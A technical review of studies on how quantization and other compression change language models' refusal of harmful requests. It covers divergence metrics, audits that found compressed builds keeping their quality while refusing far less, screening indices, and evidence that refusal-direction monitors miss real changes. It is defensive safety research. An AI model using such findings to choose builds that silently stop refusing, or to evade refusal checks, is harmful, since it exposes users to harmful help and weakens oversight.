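Xu and colleagues argue that perplexity can miss a change in refusal because it reflects all of a model's internal activations, while refusal depends on a few directions within them. If those directions carry a hundredth of the average signal energy and rounding noise is spread evenly, their ratio of noise energy to signal energy is a hundred times the average. Kaya found a change to the weights that affected refusal but barely affected likelihood, so the problem isn't limited to the cache.

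### What divergence can predict

KL divergence does give some indication of how many of a model's choices have changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) works out the relation using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Here, a flip is any change in the most likely next token, whether or not it affects the answer's correctness.

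The best predictor was another measure of divergence, total variation:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|.

Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, "Sorry" falls from 0.95 to 0.10, so the total variation is 0.85. Averaged over a text, total variation was close to the share of positions where the most likely token changed. The median ratio of that share to the average total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means the most likely token changed at about 5% of positions.

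For KL divergence the relation is

share of changed tokens ≈ κ · √(mean KL),

where κ is a constant for a given model and text. The square root arises because a small disturbance of size ε changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, while KL divergence grows with ε². Cutting the KL divergence in half therefore removes only about 29% of the changes.

The constant varies about fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.57. Felicio's typical value was 0.46 on Wikipedia text and 0.22 on GSM8K math problems. For the 4-bit Llama build with a mean divergence of 0.031, the Wikipedia value predicts that the most likely token changes at 8.1% of positions, which matches the llama.cpp measurement. On math problems, the same divergence would be expected to change it at 3.9% of positions. Most tokens in a math solution are nearly certain, so a few uncertain ones account for most of the divergence.

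KL divergence is a good way to compare builds of one model on one text. When Felicio compared pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL divergence put only 0.2% of the pairs in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, it misordered 10.8%.

But neither measure shows whether a change is for better or worse. If we swap "Sorry" and "Sure" in the earlier example, the original usually complies and the build usually refuses, but the divergence is still 2.0.

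Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested how much this matters when choosing a build. They ran 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on benchmarks of coding, math, tool use and other skills. They split the difference in score into an amount and a direction:

build's score = original's score + V · (2f − 1) / N.

If the original model and its quantized or distilled build are tested on 1,000 prompts, there might be 100 on which exactly one of them is right. The build's score is 4 points lower than the original's if the build is right on 30 of those 100, the same if it is right on 50, and 4 points higher if it is right on 70.

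Among builds close to the original, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.94 with V for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with f was weak and not statistically significant. As a result, it was no use for ranking these builds:

| Correlation of KL divergence with average benchmark score | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Builds close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
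| Clearly degraded builds | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The researchers set the cutoff for "close" at a point below which the correlation was not significant, which makes the result partly circular. However, the result held when they selected builds that kept at least 99% of the original's score. It also held for 14 variants of the measurement, including one that used the 99th percentile of divergence and others that counted only reply tokens. Each close group had only 16 or 17 builds, so a modest correlation could still exist.

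Felicio gives a more extreme example. Two pruning methods, which remove weights instead of rounding them, produced copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. These tests measured skill, but Nikolić and colleagues' formula works equally well for harmful requests if "right" means that the model refused.

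### The case for measuring divergence

Divergence is still worth measuring because it takes little work and doesn't require labeling replies as harmful or safe, so a judge's mistakes can't affect the result. A tester runs the original model once over a text, stores its probabilities, and then runs each build on the same text. For Llama 3 on WikiText-2, the stored file takes up 37 GiB, according to llama.cpp.

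It also catches badly damaged builds, as the last row of the table shows. Likelihood checks catch them too. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B gave the tokens of the original's harmless replies about 11,000 times less probability, on a geometric average, than the original did. Kaya left the build out of the analysis because it had plainly failed. Finding such a failure early saves the work of judging thousands of replies.

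Divergence can reveal changes that accuracy and flips both miss. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that gave the same answer to every question in a causal reasoning benchmark. Their accuracy stayed at about 50% down to 4 bits, with no flips, so neither measure could show whether the probabilities had changed. The same can happen with refusal. Suppose the original gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.99 after every harmful prompt, and the build gives it 0.60. If the software always picks the most likely token, both models start every reply with "Sorry". But the divergence at that token is about 0.46, and with random sampling the build would start with something else 40% of the time.

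Very small divergence values can be computed inaccurately. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on two 8-bit models that were almost identical to their originals. At 16-bit precision, the function understated the mean divergence by 19.0% for one model and 4.4% for the other, and returned impossible negative values for many tokens. Errors of that size could change which of two nearly faithful builds ranks as closer to its original, but they wouldn't make a broken build look faithful.

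A tester can reduce the dilution by measuring only the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests, and show the direction of the change by recording whether the probability of a refusal rose or fell. This would be much closer to a task-based measure, but the opening of a reply doesn't always determine whether the rest complies. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, many of Qwen2.5-3B's continuations read like a refusal at first and then began to comply.

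## What audits of quantized models found about refusal

A direct test of whether a quantized model still refuses is to give it and the original model the same harmful requests and count the refusals. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) was an early, broad study of how compression affects trustworthiness. Later audits have produced conflicting results on how much quantization changes refusal rates, and even on whether the rates rise or fall.

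### Builds that kept their quality but refused less

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the common shortcut of assuming that a build is still safe if its output is still good. The study compares 45 builds of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters: two Llama 3.2 models, two Qwen2.5 models, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. The set includes 34 GGUF builds with 2 to 8 bits, five 4-bit AWQ builds and six 4-bit GPTQ builds. Adding the six reference models gives 51 rows of results. The four smaller models are compared with their 16-bit originals, but the two 7B models are compared with 8-bit builds, so their results miss any change that 8-bit rounding had already caused.

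Each model answered 735 quality prompts, which included summaries, code and multiple-choice questions. The main quality score, BERTScore, uses a language model to measure how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. Another 468 prompts tested safety. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a more detailed account of the same experiments, these included 100 plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench set and 120 jailbreaks. The refusal rate is the share of these 220 that the model declined, so one reply changes it by 0.45 percentage points. The other safety prompts tested truthfulness and social bias.

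Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. The study lists nine such builds and one near case, whose quality fell by slightly more than 2 points:

| Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals (keywords) | Change in refusals (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
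| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 2-bit GGUF (near case) | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The classification is based on keyword matching, in which a program searches the replies for about 15 typical refusal phrases. Kadadekar also had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge the replies. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) lists both results for most of these builds. By the judge's labels, all three GGUF builds in the table lost less than 10 points, so none would count as dangerous. The five AWQ and GPTQ builds with listed judge results all lost more than 20 points.

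Keyword matching works especially badly for Mistral, which often declines with phrases the keywords miss, such as "I must clarify that I". The refusal rate of its 8-bit reference was 23.6% by keywords and 91.3% by the judge, so the keyword rate could fall by at most 23.6 points. The largest change the judge measured was 56.8 points among AWQ builds and 51.4 among GPTQ builds. None of the smaller models changed that much, so at least one 7B build of each kind must have lost far more refusals than the keyword results suggested.

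Keyword matching can also wrongly suggest that a model has stopped refusing. For the 2-bit GGUF build of Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 36.8% when measured by keywords, but only from 100% to 97.7% when measured by the judge. The build may have refused in unusual words, or the judge may have mistaken garbled text for refusals. Adding a second model as a judge did not change Kadadekar's list of dangerous builds, but no person labeled the replies.

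### The gap between formats

Despite these problems, the formats differ greatly. By the judge's labels, no GGUF build at Q4_K_M or above changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. By the keyword count, all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds refused less than their references, and seven of them are on the hidden-danger list. The other four also fell in quality, so a quality check would have given some warning.

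The number of bits doesn't explain the gap between Q4_K_M, which uses about 4.85 bits per weight, and AWQ and GPTQ, which use about 4. GGUF builds with only about 3.5 bits per weight still refused more often than the AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model. This was true for all four of the smaller models and by both methods of counting.

The software might explain part of it. The reference models and GGUF builds ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Python library. The comparison includes no unquantized model running in Transformers, so it can't separate the effects of 4-bit rounding and switching programs.

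The quality scores make this a serious concern. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B beat their original by more than 8 points on BERTScore and by 26 and 27 points on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with a reference answer. These scores come from a separate set of ordinary prompts with little to refuse. Banterhearts suggests that the builds scored better because they complied with harmful requests at length instead of giving short refusals, but that probably doesn't explain gains on ordinary prompts. Because two different quantizers appear to improve the model by almost the same amount, a likelier cause is a difference in how the program that ran the original and the one that ran the builds format the prompt or end the reply. Running the original in Transformers would show whether this is right and whether the difference also affected refusals.

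The cutoff also matters. By the keyword count, the Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B lost 22 of 220 refusals, exactly 10 points, and its quality fell by 0.9. Under the rule as written, it is the only hidden danger at Q4_K_M, but the list omits it. The judge found a 100% refusal rate for both this build and its original.

Kadadekar's other argument against the shortcut is weaker. For 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the study checks whether each model's higher-quality builds are also safer. For every pair, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. But chance alone would produce nearly the same result. If each of the six models were equally likely to show either sign, all six would agree one time in 32, so about 35 of the 36 pairs would have mixed signs. Kadadekar also treats the list of dangerous builds as the decisive evidence, rather than the correlations.

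That list shows that good quality scores can't replace a safety test. It is weaker evidence that AWQ and GPTQ are dangerous in general, because all the models are small, the builds use default settings, and the prompts are single messages in English.

### Audits with milder results

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, as 8-bit GPTQ builds and as 4-bit AWQ builds, using six sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most likely one, and at higher settings it picks others more often. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies.

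In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often on the 4-bit build than on the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest of the nine, whose rate of successful attacks rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature was a larger risk than quantization. At a temperature of 1.0, the measure of how often a model's decisions changed reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Combining quantization with a high temperature mostly did no more harm than the two did separately.

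Prasad and Pal suggest that 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. In Kadadekar's tests, the original Llama-3.2-1B refused every harmful request, according to the judge's labels, while its AWQ-quantized version refused only 62.6%. This is a counterexample unless the change of software caused the drop.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, looked for the safest method and didn't find one. They tested AWQ and three less common methods. QUIK leaves some important weights unrounded, while QuIP# and AQLM replace groups of weights with entries from a codebook. The test set has 1,067 questions, which the researchers selected from a larger set called XSafety. They kept questions that GPT-4o thought a model would probably decline to answer, then removed poor ones by hand. The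 judge was Gemma 2 27B, which agreed with human experts on 92% of replies. These are the shares of safe replies, with each build's change in points:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | +0.2 | −8.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | −8.6 | −5.3 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | −8.8 | −14.7 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | −4.0 | −6.9 |

Of the 4-bit methods, QUIK was the safest for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4 bits. Kaya describes a version of this audit with 66 quantized variants, in which no method was consistently the safest either.

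To check their test, Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on an "abliterated" copy of Llama, whose internal signal for refusal had been deliberately removed. Only 63.3% of its replies were safe, so the test can detect a model that has stopped refusing. The size of the measured drop still depends on the choice of questions. On the full XSafety set, the AWQ build of Llama lost only 0.6 points instead of 3.6.

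Five language experts labeled replies from the original Llama and its 2-bit QuIP# build. The share of safe replies, which need not be refusals, fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. About half of that drop came from unsafe replies, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. Almost all the rest came from gibberish or repeated text, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. A keyword count would treat both kinds of reply as missing refusals, although only the unsafe ones give users harmful help.

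The two methods of rounding to 4 bits can have opposite effects on the same model's refusals. One model in *Jagged Robustness* (2026) fulfilled 14.7% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline. The share rose to 19.0% with the INT4 format and fell to 11.0% with AWQ. These percentages fit a test of 300 prompts, which would mean that the INT4 version fulfilled 13 more requests than the original and the AWQ version 11 fewer.

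### Why the audits disagree

The three larger audits differ in almost every part of the test:

| | Kadadekar | Kharinaev and colleagues | Prasad and Pal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | 9, from six families |
| Formats | GGUF (2 to 8 bits), AWQ and GPTQ (4 bits) | AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM (2 or 4 bits) | AWQ (4 bits), GPTQ (8 bits) |
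| Size of test | 220 harmful requests | 1,067 questions | about 2,000 replies per setting |
| Judge | Keywords and Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 2 27B, checked against people | Six models |
| Outcome | Refusals | Safe replies | Successful attacks |
| Change at 4 bits | Q4_K_M: within 3 points; AWQ and GPTQ: down by up to 57 | Between −8.6 and +0.2 points | No increase for 7 of 9 models; SmolLM3-3B: +17.5 points |

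The choice of model explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In Kharinaev and colleagues' AWQ build of Mistral-7B, the rate of safe replies fell by 1.7 points. In Kadadekar's AWQ build of a Mistral-7B model, the refusal rate fell by 15.9 points by the keyword count, and possibly by much more by the judge's count. The method is called AWQ in both audits, but the prompts, the outcome measured and the software around the model differed, so the name alone doesn't adequately describe what an audit tested.

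The difficulty of the prompts limits which changes a test can detect. Kadadekar's judge counted 100% refusals for the original Llama-3.2-3B, so the test could not detect an increase in refusals after quantization. The same original model complied with 45.0% of Kaya's harder jailbreaks, so that test could detect that the 4-bit build complied less often.

The number of replies generated per request also affects how safe a model looks. *Q-resafe* (2025) generated 49 replies to each request with different sampling settings. In one example, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past the model's safety training. If a model complies with a request 2% of the time, a test with one reply will usually record a refusal. With 49 independent replies, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.98⁴⁹, or about 63%, so a test that counts the request as a failure if any reply complies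 would make the same model look far less safe.

*Q-resafe* also proposes a way to patch a quantized model to restore its safety. Patching changes the model, so the patched version needs its own comparison with the original, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

None of this evidence supports a rule that a certain number of bits is safe. Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusion for quantized caches after testing eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters. The precision at which refusal began to collapse differed by four bits between model families.

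### Screening builds instead of testing them

If no format is reliably safe, someone has to test each build, and a quick way to flag suspicious ones would save work. Kadadekar found that builds that refused less often also worded their remaining refusals differently. The original Llama-3.2-1B usually began with "I can't assist with", while the most common opening from its GPTQ build was "I can't fulfill that". The remaining refusals also became more varied and longer, by about 190 tokens on average in one Qwen build.

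The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four such changes into one score:

RTSI = Σ wᵢ · φᵢ.

The four features are the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are distinct, the entropy of the openings (a measure of how evenly refusals are spread across them) and the average length of a refusal. For each feature, φᵢ is the size of the change from the reference, rescaled so that the smallest change among the builds is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight wᵢ is proportional to how strongly the feature correlated with the loss of refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk, and 0.40 or more counts as high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43.

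The index flagged 22 of the 45 builds, including all ten dangerous ones (counting the near case), and put the other 23 in the low-risk group. Kadadekar compared the index with simpler screens that left about as many builds in the low-risk group. A screen based on the change in the share of distinct openings caught nine of the ten, and one based on the raw change in the refusal rate caught eight.

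The refusal rate missed some dangerous builds, apparently because the screening data come from the 100 AdvBench requests alone. In those data, Phi-2's GPTQ build lost 90.0 points, compared with 55.5 on all 220 prompts. Since the definition of a dangerous build includes a fall of at least 10 points in refusal rate, flagging every build with that loss on the full set would catch all ten. It would flag 17 builds in total, five fewer than the index did.

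Kadadekar calibrated the index on the same 45 builds that it then classified. The results didn't change when Kadadekar left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights from the other 44 and scored the missing one. But the choice of features and cutoffs still came from all 45 builds, and the other 44 included builds of the same model. Leaving out a whole model at a time would be a harder test. The index caught all ten dangerous builds, but even if those builds were independent, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar therefore presents the index as a way to decide which builds need testing first, and says that anyone using it on other models or prompts should recalibrate it.

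The index showed another weakness when applied to published data from two different models, one of which had refused 79 of 100 requests and the other none. The second model had no refusals to analyze, so its features were undefined and the index returned 0.0, the lowest possible risk. Kadadekar treats this result as insufficient data because the index is meant for builds of a single model. But a build could also stop refusing altogether, so a screen based on the wording of refusals must first check that the build refused any requests.

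Measurements inside the model did no better. Kadadekar tried four of them on the AWQ and GPTQ builds:

- The change in uncertainty about the first token of the reply did not separate the hidden dangers from the other builds.
- The direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusal barely moved. Its cosine similarity to the original direction, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that had lost most of their refusals.
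- Changes in the model's confidence had almost no relation to the danger.
- Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of dangerous and other builds alike.

These failures are limited evidence. The test had only eleven quantized builds, and the four not labeled hidden dangers had also seen their refusal rates fall by about 14 to 48 points. They escaped the label because their quality had dropped too. A probe that perfectly detected lost refusals would have flagged both groups and failed to separate them. A fairer test would include GGUF builds that still refuse normally.

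Calculating the index also takes most of the work of a direct test, because a tester has to run the build on harmful requests and collect its refusals. Generating all the replies in Kadadekar's safety runs took about 35 GPU-hours, or roughly 40 minutes for each of the 51 rows. About half of the prompts were general-knowledge questions. Judging the replies took another 15 GPU-hours, or about 18 minutes per row. Xu and colleagues describe their direct test of refusal as a 35-minute audit.

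## Whether the specific rounding error or its size changes refusal

Audits disagree about how quantization affects refusal, and there are two possible explanations. The size of the rounding error may be what matters, in which case any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would shift a given model's refusal in the same direction, and audits disagree because they test different models. Or the specific pattern of rounding errors may matter, in which case one 4-bit build of a model could refuse more than the original while another refuses less. If the first explanation were right, one careful test of a model at 4 bits would cover all its 4-bit builds.

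Kaya tested whether changes in refusal depend on the specific rounding error or on its size. The experiment disturbed the weights of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in a pattern no quantizer produced, and checked whether refusal changed in the same way. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, though in a private repository rather than a public registry.

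Each comparison paired two models' answers to the same prompts, so only the prompts on which their labels differ can change the rate. If a build has no overall tendency toward compliance or refusal, those prompts should split about evenly between the two directions, like coin tosses.

### The 8-bit baseline

Kaya first measured how much the labels change when the model has hardly changed. Running the same weights again gave identical text for all 100 replies in each of the two models checked, so the software added no randomness. An 8-bit build barely changes the likelihood of reference text, but it rewrote most replies. These are the results for 562 harmful requests with the opening of a compliant reply supplied:

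| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | Labels changed, 8-bit | Shift, 8-bit (points) | Labels changed, 4-bit | Shift, 4-bit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

A positive shift means more harmful replies. None of the 8-bit shifts differs significantly from zero. Kaya's explanation is that many of these replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny disturbance changes an early token, and the rest of the reply can then either comply or refuse.

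Churn alone is poor evidence of harm. In the Llama row, the 4-bit build changed the label on 18.5% of prompts, but the rate stayed exactly the same. Churn is even less informative with random sampling, since two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, close to the 19.4% disagreement between a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* supports using such a baseline. In two models that make decisions, 4-bit builds changed at least 5 percentage points more decisions than restarts, batch changes or a switch of software. The researchers had predicted that switching software at 16 bits would change at least as many decisions as 8-bit rounding, but it changed fewer. On a 27B model, the switch changed 16 decisions and an 8-bit GGUF build changed 25, which was too close to separate the two effects.

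### Two shifts in opposite directions

At 4 bits, Kaya found one clear shift in each of two models. With the opening supplied, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The judge's label differed on 101 prompts, and on 68 of those the 4-bit build gave the harmful reply. Kaya also labeled a sample of replies by hand, without knowing which build produced them, and found a larger shift in the same direction. Nobody else labeled the sample, so Kaya's judgment of which replies were harmful was not checked.

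Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way, with compliance on 400 jailbreak prompts falling from 45.0% to 34.8% when the model was free to begin its own reply. The original alone complied with 54 of the 67 prompts on which the labels differed, and the build alone complied with the other 13. The build also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

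Kaya first noticed the Llama effect on 200 other jailbreak prompts, where the drop was 14.5 points. Qwen3-4B's build also seemed to comply 10.0 points more often on those prompts. On the 400 new prompts, that increase shrank to 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Without these held-out prompts, the study would have reported a large shift in Qwen3-4B.

Each shift appeared in only one setting. Llama's rate of harmful replies stayed the same when the opening was supplied, and Qwen2.5-3B's build complied with the jailbreaks 2.3 points less often than its original, a difference that was not significant. When Kaya also supplied a compliant opening for the jailbreak prompts, Llama's drop nearly vanished (−1.3 points), which suggests that the drop depends on Llama generating its own first words. Qwen2.5-3B showed no increase on those prompts even with an opening,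 so its shift may also depend on the kind of request.

### Real and artificial rounding errors

The main experiment uses copies of the original whose weights Kaya altered on purpose. The four weights in the earlier rounding example had errors of −0.01, +0.02, −0.04 and 0. The controls would change them like this:

| Version | Errors in the four weights | Overall size |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | −0.01, +0.02, −0.04, 0 | 0.046 |
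| Mirror image | +0.01, −0.02, +0.04, 0 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled | −0.04, 0, +0.02, −0.01 | 0.046 |
| Random noise | +0.03, −0.02, +0.01, −0.026 | 0.046 |
| Half size | −0.005, +0.01, −0.02, 0 | 0.023 |
| Double size | −0.02, +0.04, −0.08, 0 | 0.092 |

The overall size of the error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights and scaled the random noise to match the real error in every row of every weight matrix.

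If only the error's size mattered, the mirror image, the shuffled errors and the noise should all change refusal the same way the real error does. If the pattern mattered, the mirror image should have the opposite effect, the effects of the shuffled errors and the noise should scatter around zero, and the real error's effect should grow with the error's size. To check the method, Kaya also added the real error to a 16-bit copy, which should reproduce the 4-bit build's behavior.

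| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to a 16-bit copy | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

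The results fit the explanation that the specific rounding error changes refusal, rather than its size. The six shuffled and random versions average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. The mirror-image errors change refusal in the opposite direction from the real errors. Neither change is significant alone, but both differ clearly from the real build's result.

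The Llama column is the stronger evidence against size as the explanation. Six disturbances of the same size changed refusal in that model by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so size alone can't determine whether refusal rises or falls.

It is less certain that real rounding error affects refusal differently from a random disturbance. The six Llama controls have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is less than two standard deviations from their average. If the real error were another random draw, it would be the most extreme of the seven one time in seven. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where a 4-bit build had already shifted, which makes an extreme real result more likely. The shuffled versions of Llama all moved in the same direction as the real build, by about half as much on average. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift doesn't reverse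 with the sign of the error, so part of it may be a general tendency of the model.

The half-size build raised Llama's average negative log-likelihood by 0.005 per token, which is about a 0.5% rise in perplexity. A routine perplexity check would probably miss that, yet the build complied 5.8 points less often. Halving the error roughly halved the shift in compliance but cut the loss of likelihood to about an eighth, from 0.038 to 0.005. No quantizer produces this build, but its error is about as large as one would expect at 5 bits, because each extra bit halves the rounding step.

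### Formats at similar sizes

Real quantizers offer another test, since they produce different errors at nearly the same number of bits:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | excluded (failed build) | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
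| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

MXFP4 is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values. For every model, the MXFP4 build lost more likelihood than any other usable build, but it didn't make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant. Llama lost less likelihood at 4 bits than either of the other models, yet its refusal behavior shifted the most. General damage therefore doesn't explain the changes in refusal, at least as measured by likelihood; Kaya ran no task benchmarks.

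Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's rate of harmful replies, though it changed the label on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama. The extra half bit per weight doesn't explain Qwen's result, because a round-to-nearest build with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and raised Qwen's rate of harmful replies by 4.1 points.

The MXFP4 result for Llama is harder to explain with Kaya's account. The MXFP4 error barely resembles the round-to-nearest error (median cosine similarity 0.07), but both made Llama much less compliant. This could be a coincidence, or both errors could reflect the general tendency that the shuffled versions suggest.

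These differences help explain the audits' results. Kadadekar also found little change in refusals at Q4_K_M, but the refusal rate of that study's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 22.7 points, while Kaya's AWQ build of the same model was about as compliant as the original. The two studies used different prompts and made their AWQ builds with different software, so the builds have different rounding errors even though they share a name. Q4_K_M files can also differ from one another. Kaya made those files without an importance matrix, and a file made with one would round many weights differently.

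### First words and the refusal direction

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that refusal depends heavily on a reply's first few tokens, and Kaya suspected that this might help make refusal fragile. Kaya's results fit this suspicion, as the original Qwen2.5-3B complied with 18.0% of the 562 harmful requests when given an opening for its reply and 1.6% without one.

Another reason is that rounding leaves the model's refusal direction almost intact. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that this single direction in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt, largely controls refusal. Kadadekar found that the direction stays almost intact under AWQ and GPTQ, and Kaya cites a study by Chhabra and Khalili (2025) that found cosine similarities above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ builds.

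An intact direction doesn't guarantee that the model's activations stay in the same place along it. Kaya therefore measured their position on each prompt,

projection = h · r,

where h is the list of activations just before the model starts generating and r is the original's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A lower projection should mean a weaker tendency to refuse.

The real errors moved both models as expected. Qwen2.5-3B's projection fell by 0.80 when it became more compliant, and Llama's rose by 0.13 when it became less so. The mirror images moved them the opposite way. But the projection was a poor predictor of behavior:

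- A random-noise version of Qwen2.5-3B lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, without making the model more compliant.
- The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B build lowered it by 1.42 on jailbreak prompts, where its compliance didn't significantly change.
- The double-size error made Llama the least compliant of all its builds, but lowered its projection by 0.33 when it should have raised it.

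Across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 and not statistically significant. Across 14 builds of Llama, it was −0.54 and barely significant (p = 0.047). A monitor that tracked only this projection would raise false alarms and miss real changes.

### Decisions with thin margins

A different account starts from how close each decision was in the original model. Let the margin m be the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying, so that it refuses when m is positive. Rounding adds some error to the margin, and the decision flips if the error is large enough to change its sign. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is

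P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of half a standard deviation flips 31% of the time. At two standard deviations the chance is 2.3%, and at four it is about 0.003%.

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested this on reward models, which score replies and are often used to train other models. For these models, the margin is the difference between the scores of two replies. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit quantizer, 89% to 100% of the flipped preferences had margins below 2σ. The formula overestimated the overall flip rate in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%.

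Other studies report the same pattern. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models and found that a model's uncertainty strongly influenced which of its responses changed. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, most mistakes after quantization were ones the original model already made, and only 0.18% were new. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses margins to explain why the models it tested kept refusing openly harmful requests at low precision while their open-ended answers became more biased. Training reinforces such refusals directly, which should give them wide margins.

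Thin margins can explain which prompts are likely to change, but they don't fully explain the direction of the overall shift. Random errors can move the refusal rate if more prompts sit just on one side of the boundary than on the other. If 100 prompts have margins of +0.5σ and 40 have margins of −0.5σ, about 31 refusals would turn into compliance and about 12 would go the other way, so the refusal rate would fall. The mirror image of a purely random error would lower the rate just as much. In Kaya's experiment, however, the mirror images moved the rate in the opposite direction from the real errors, which suggests that each real error also pushed many prompts in a common direction. Half the difference between the real and mirror results gives an estimate of that push, +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama.

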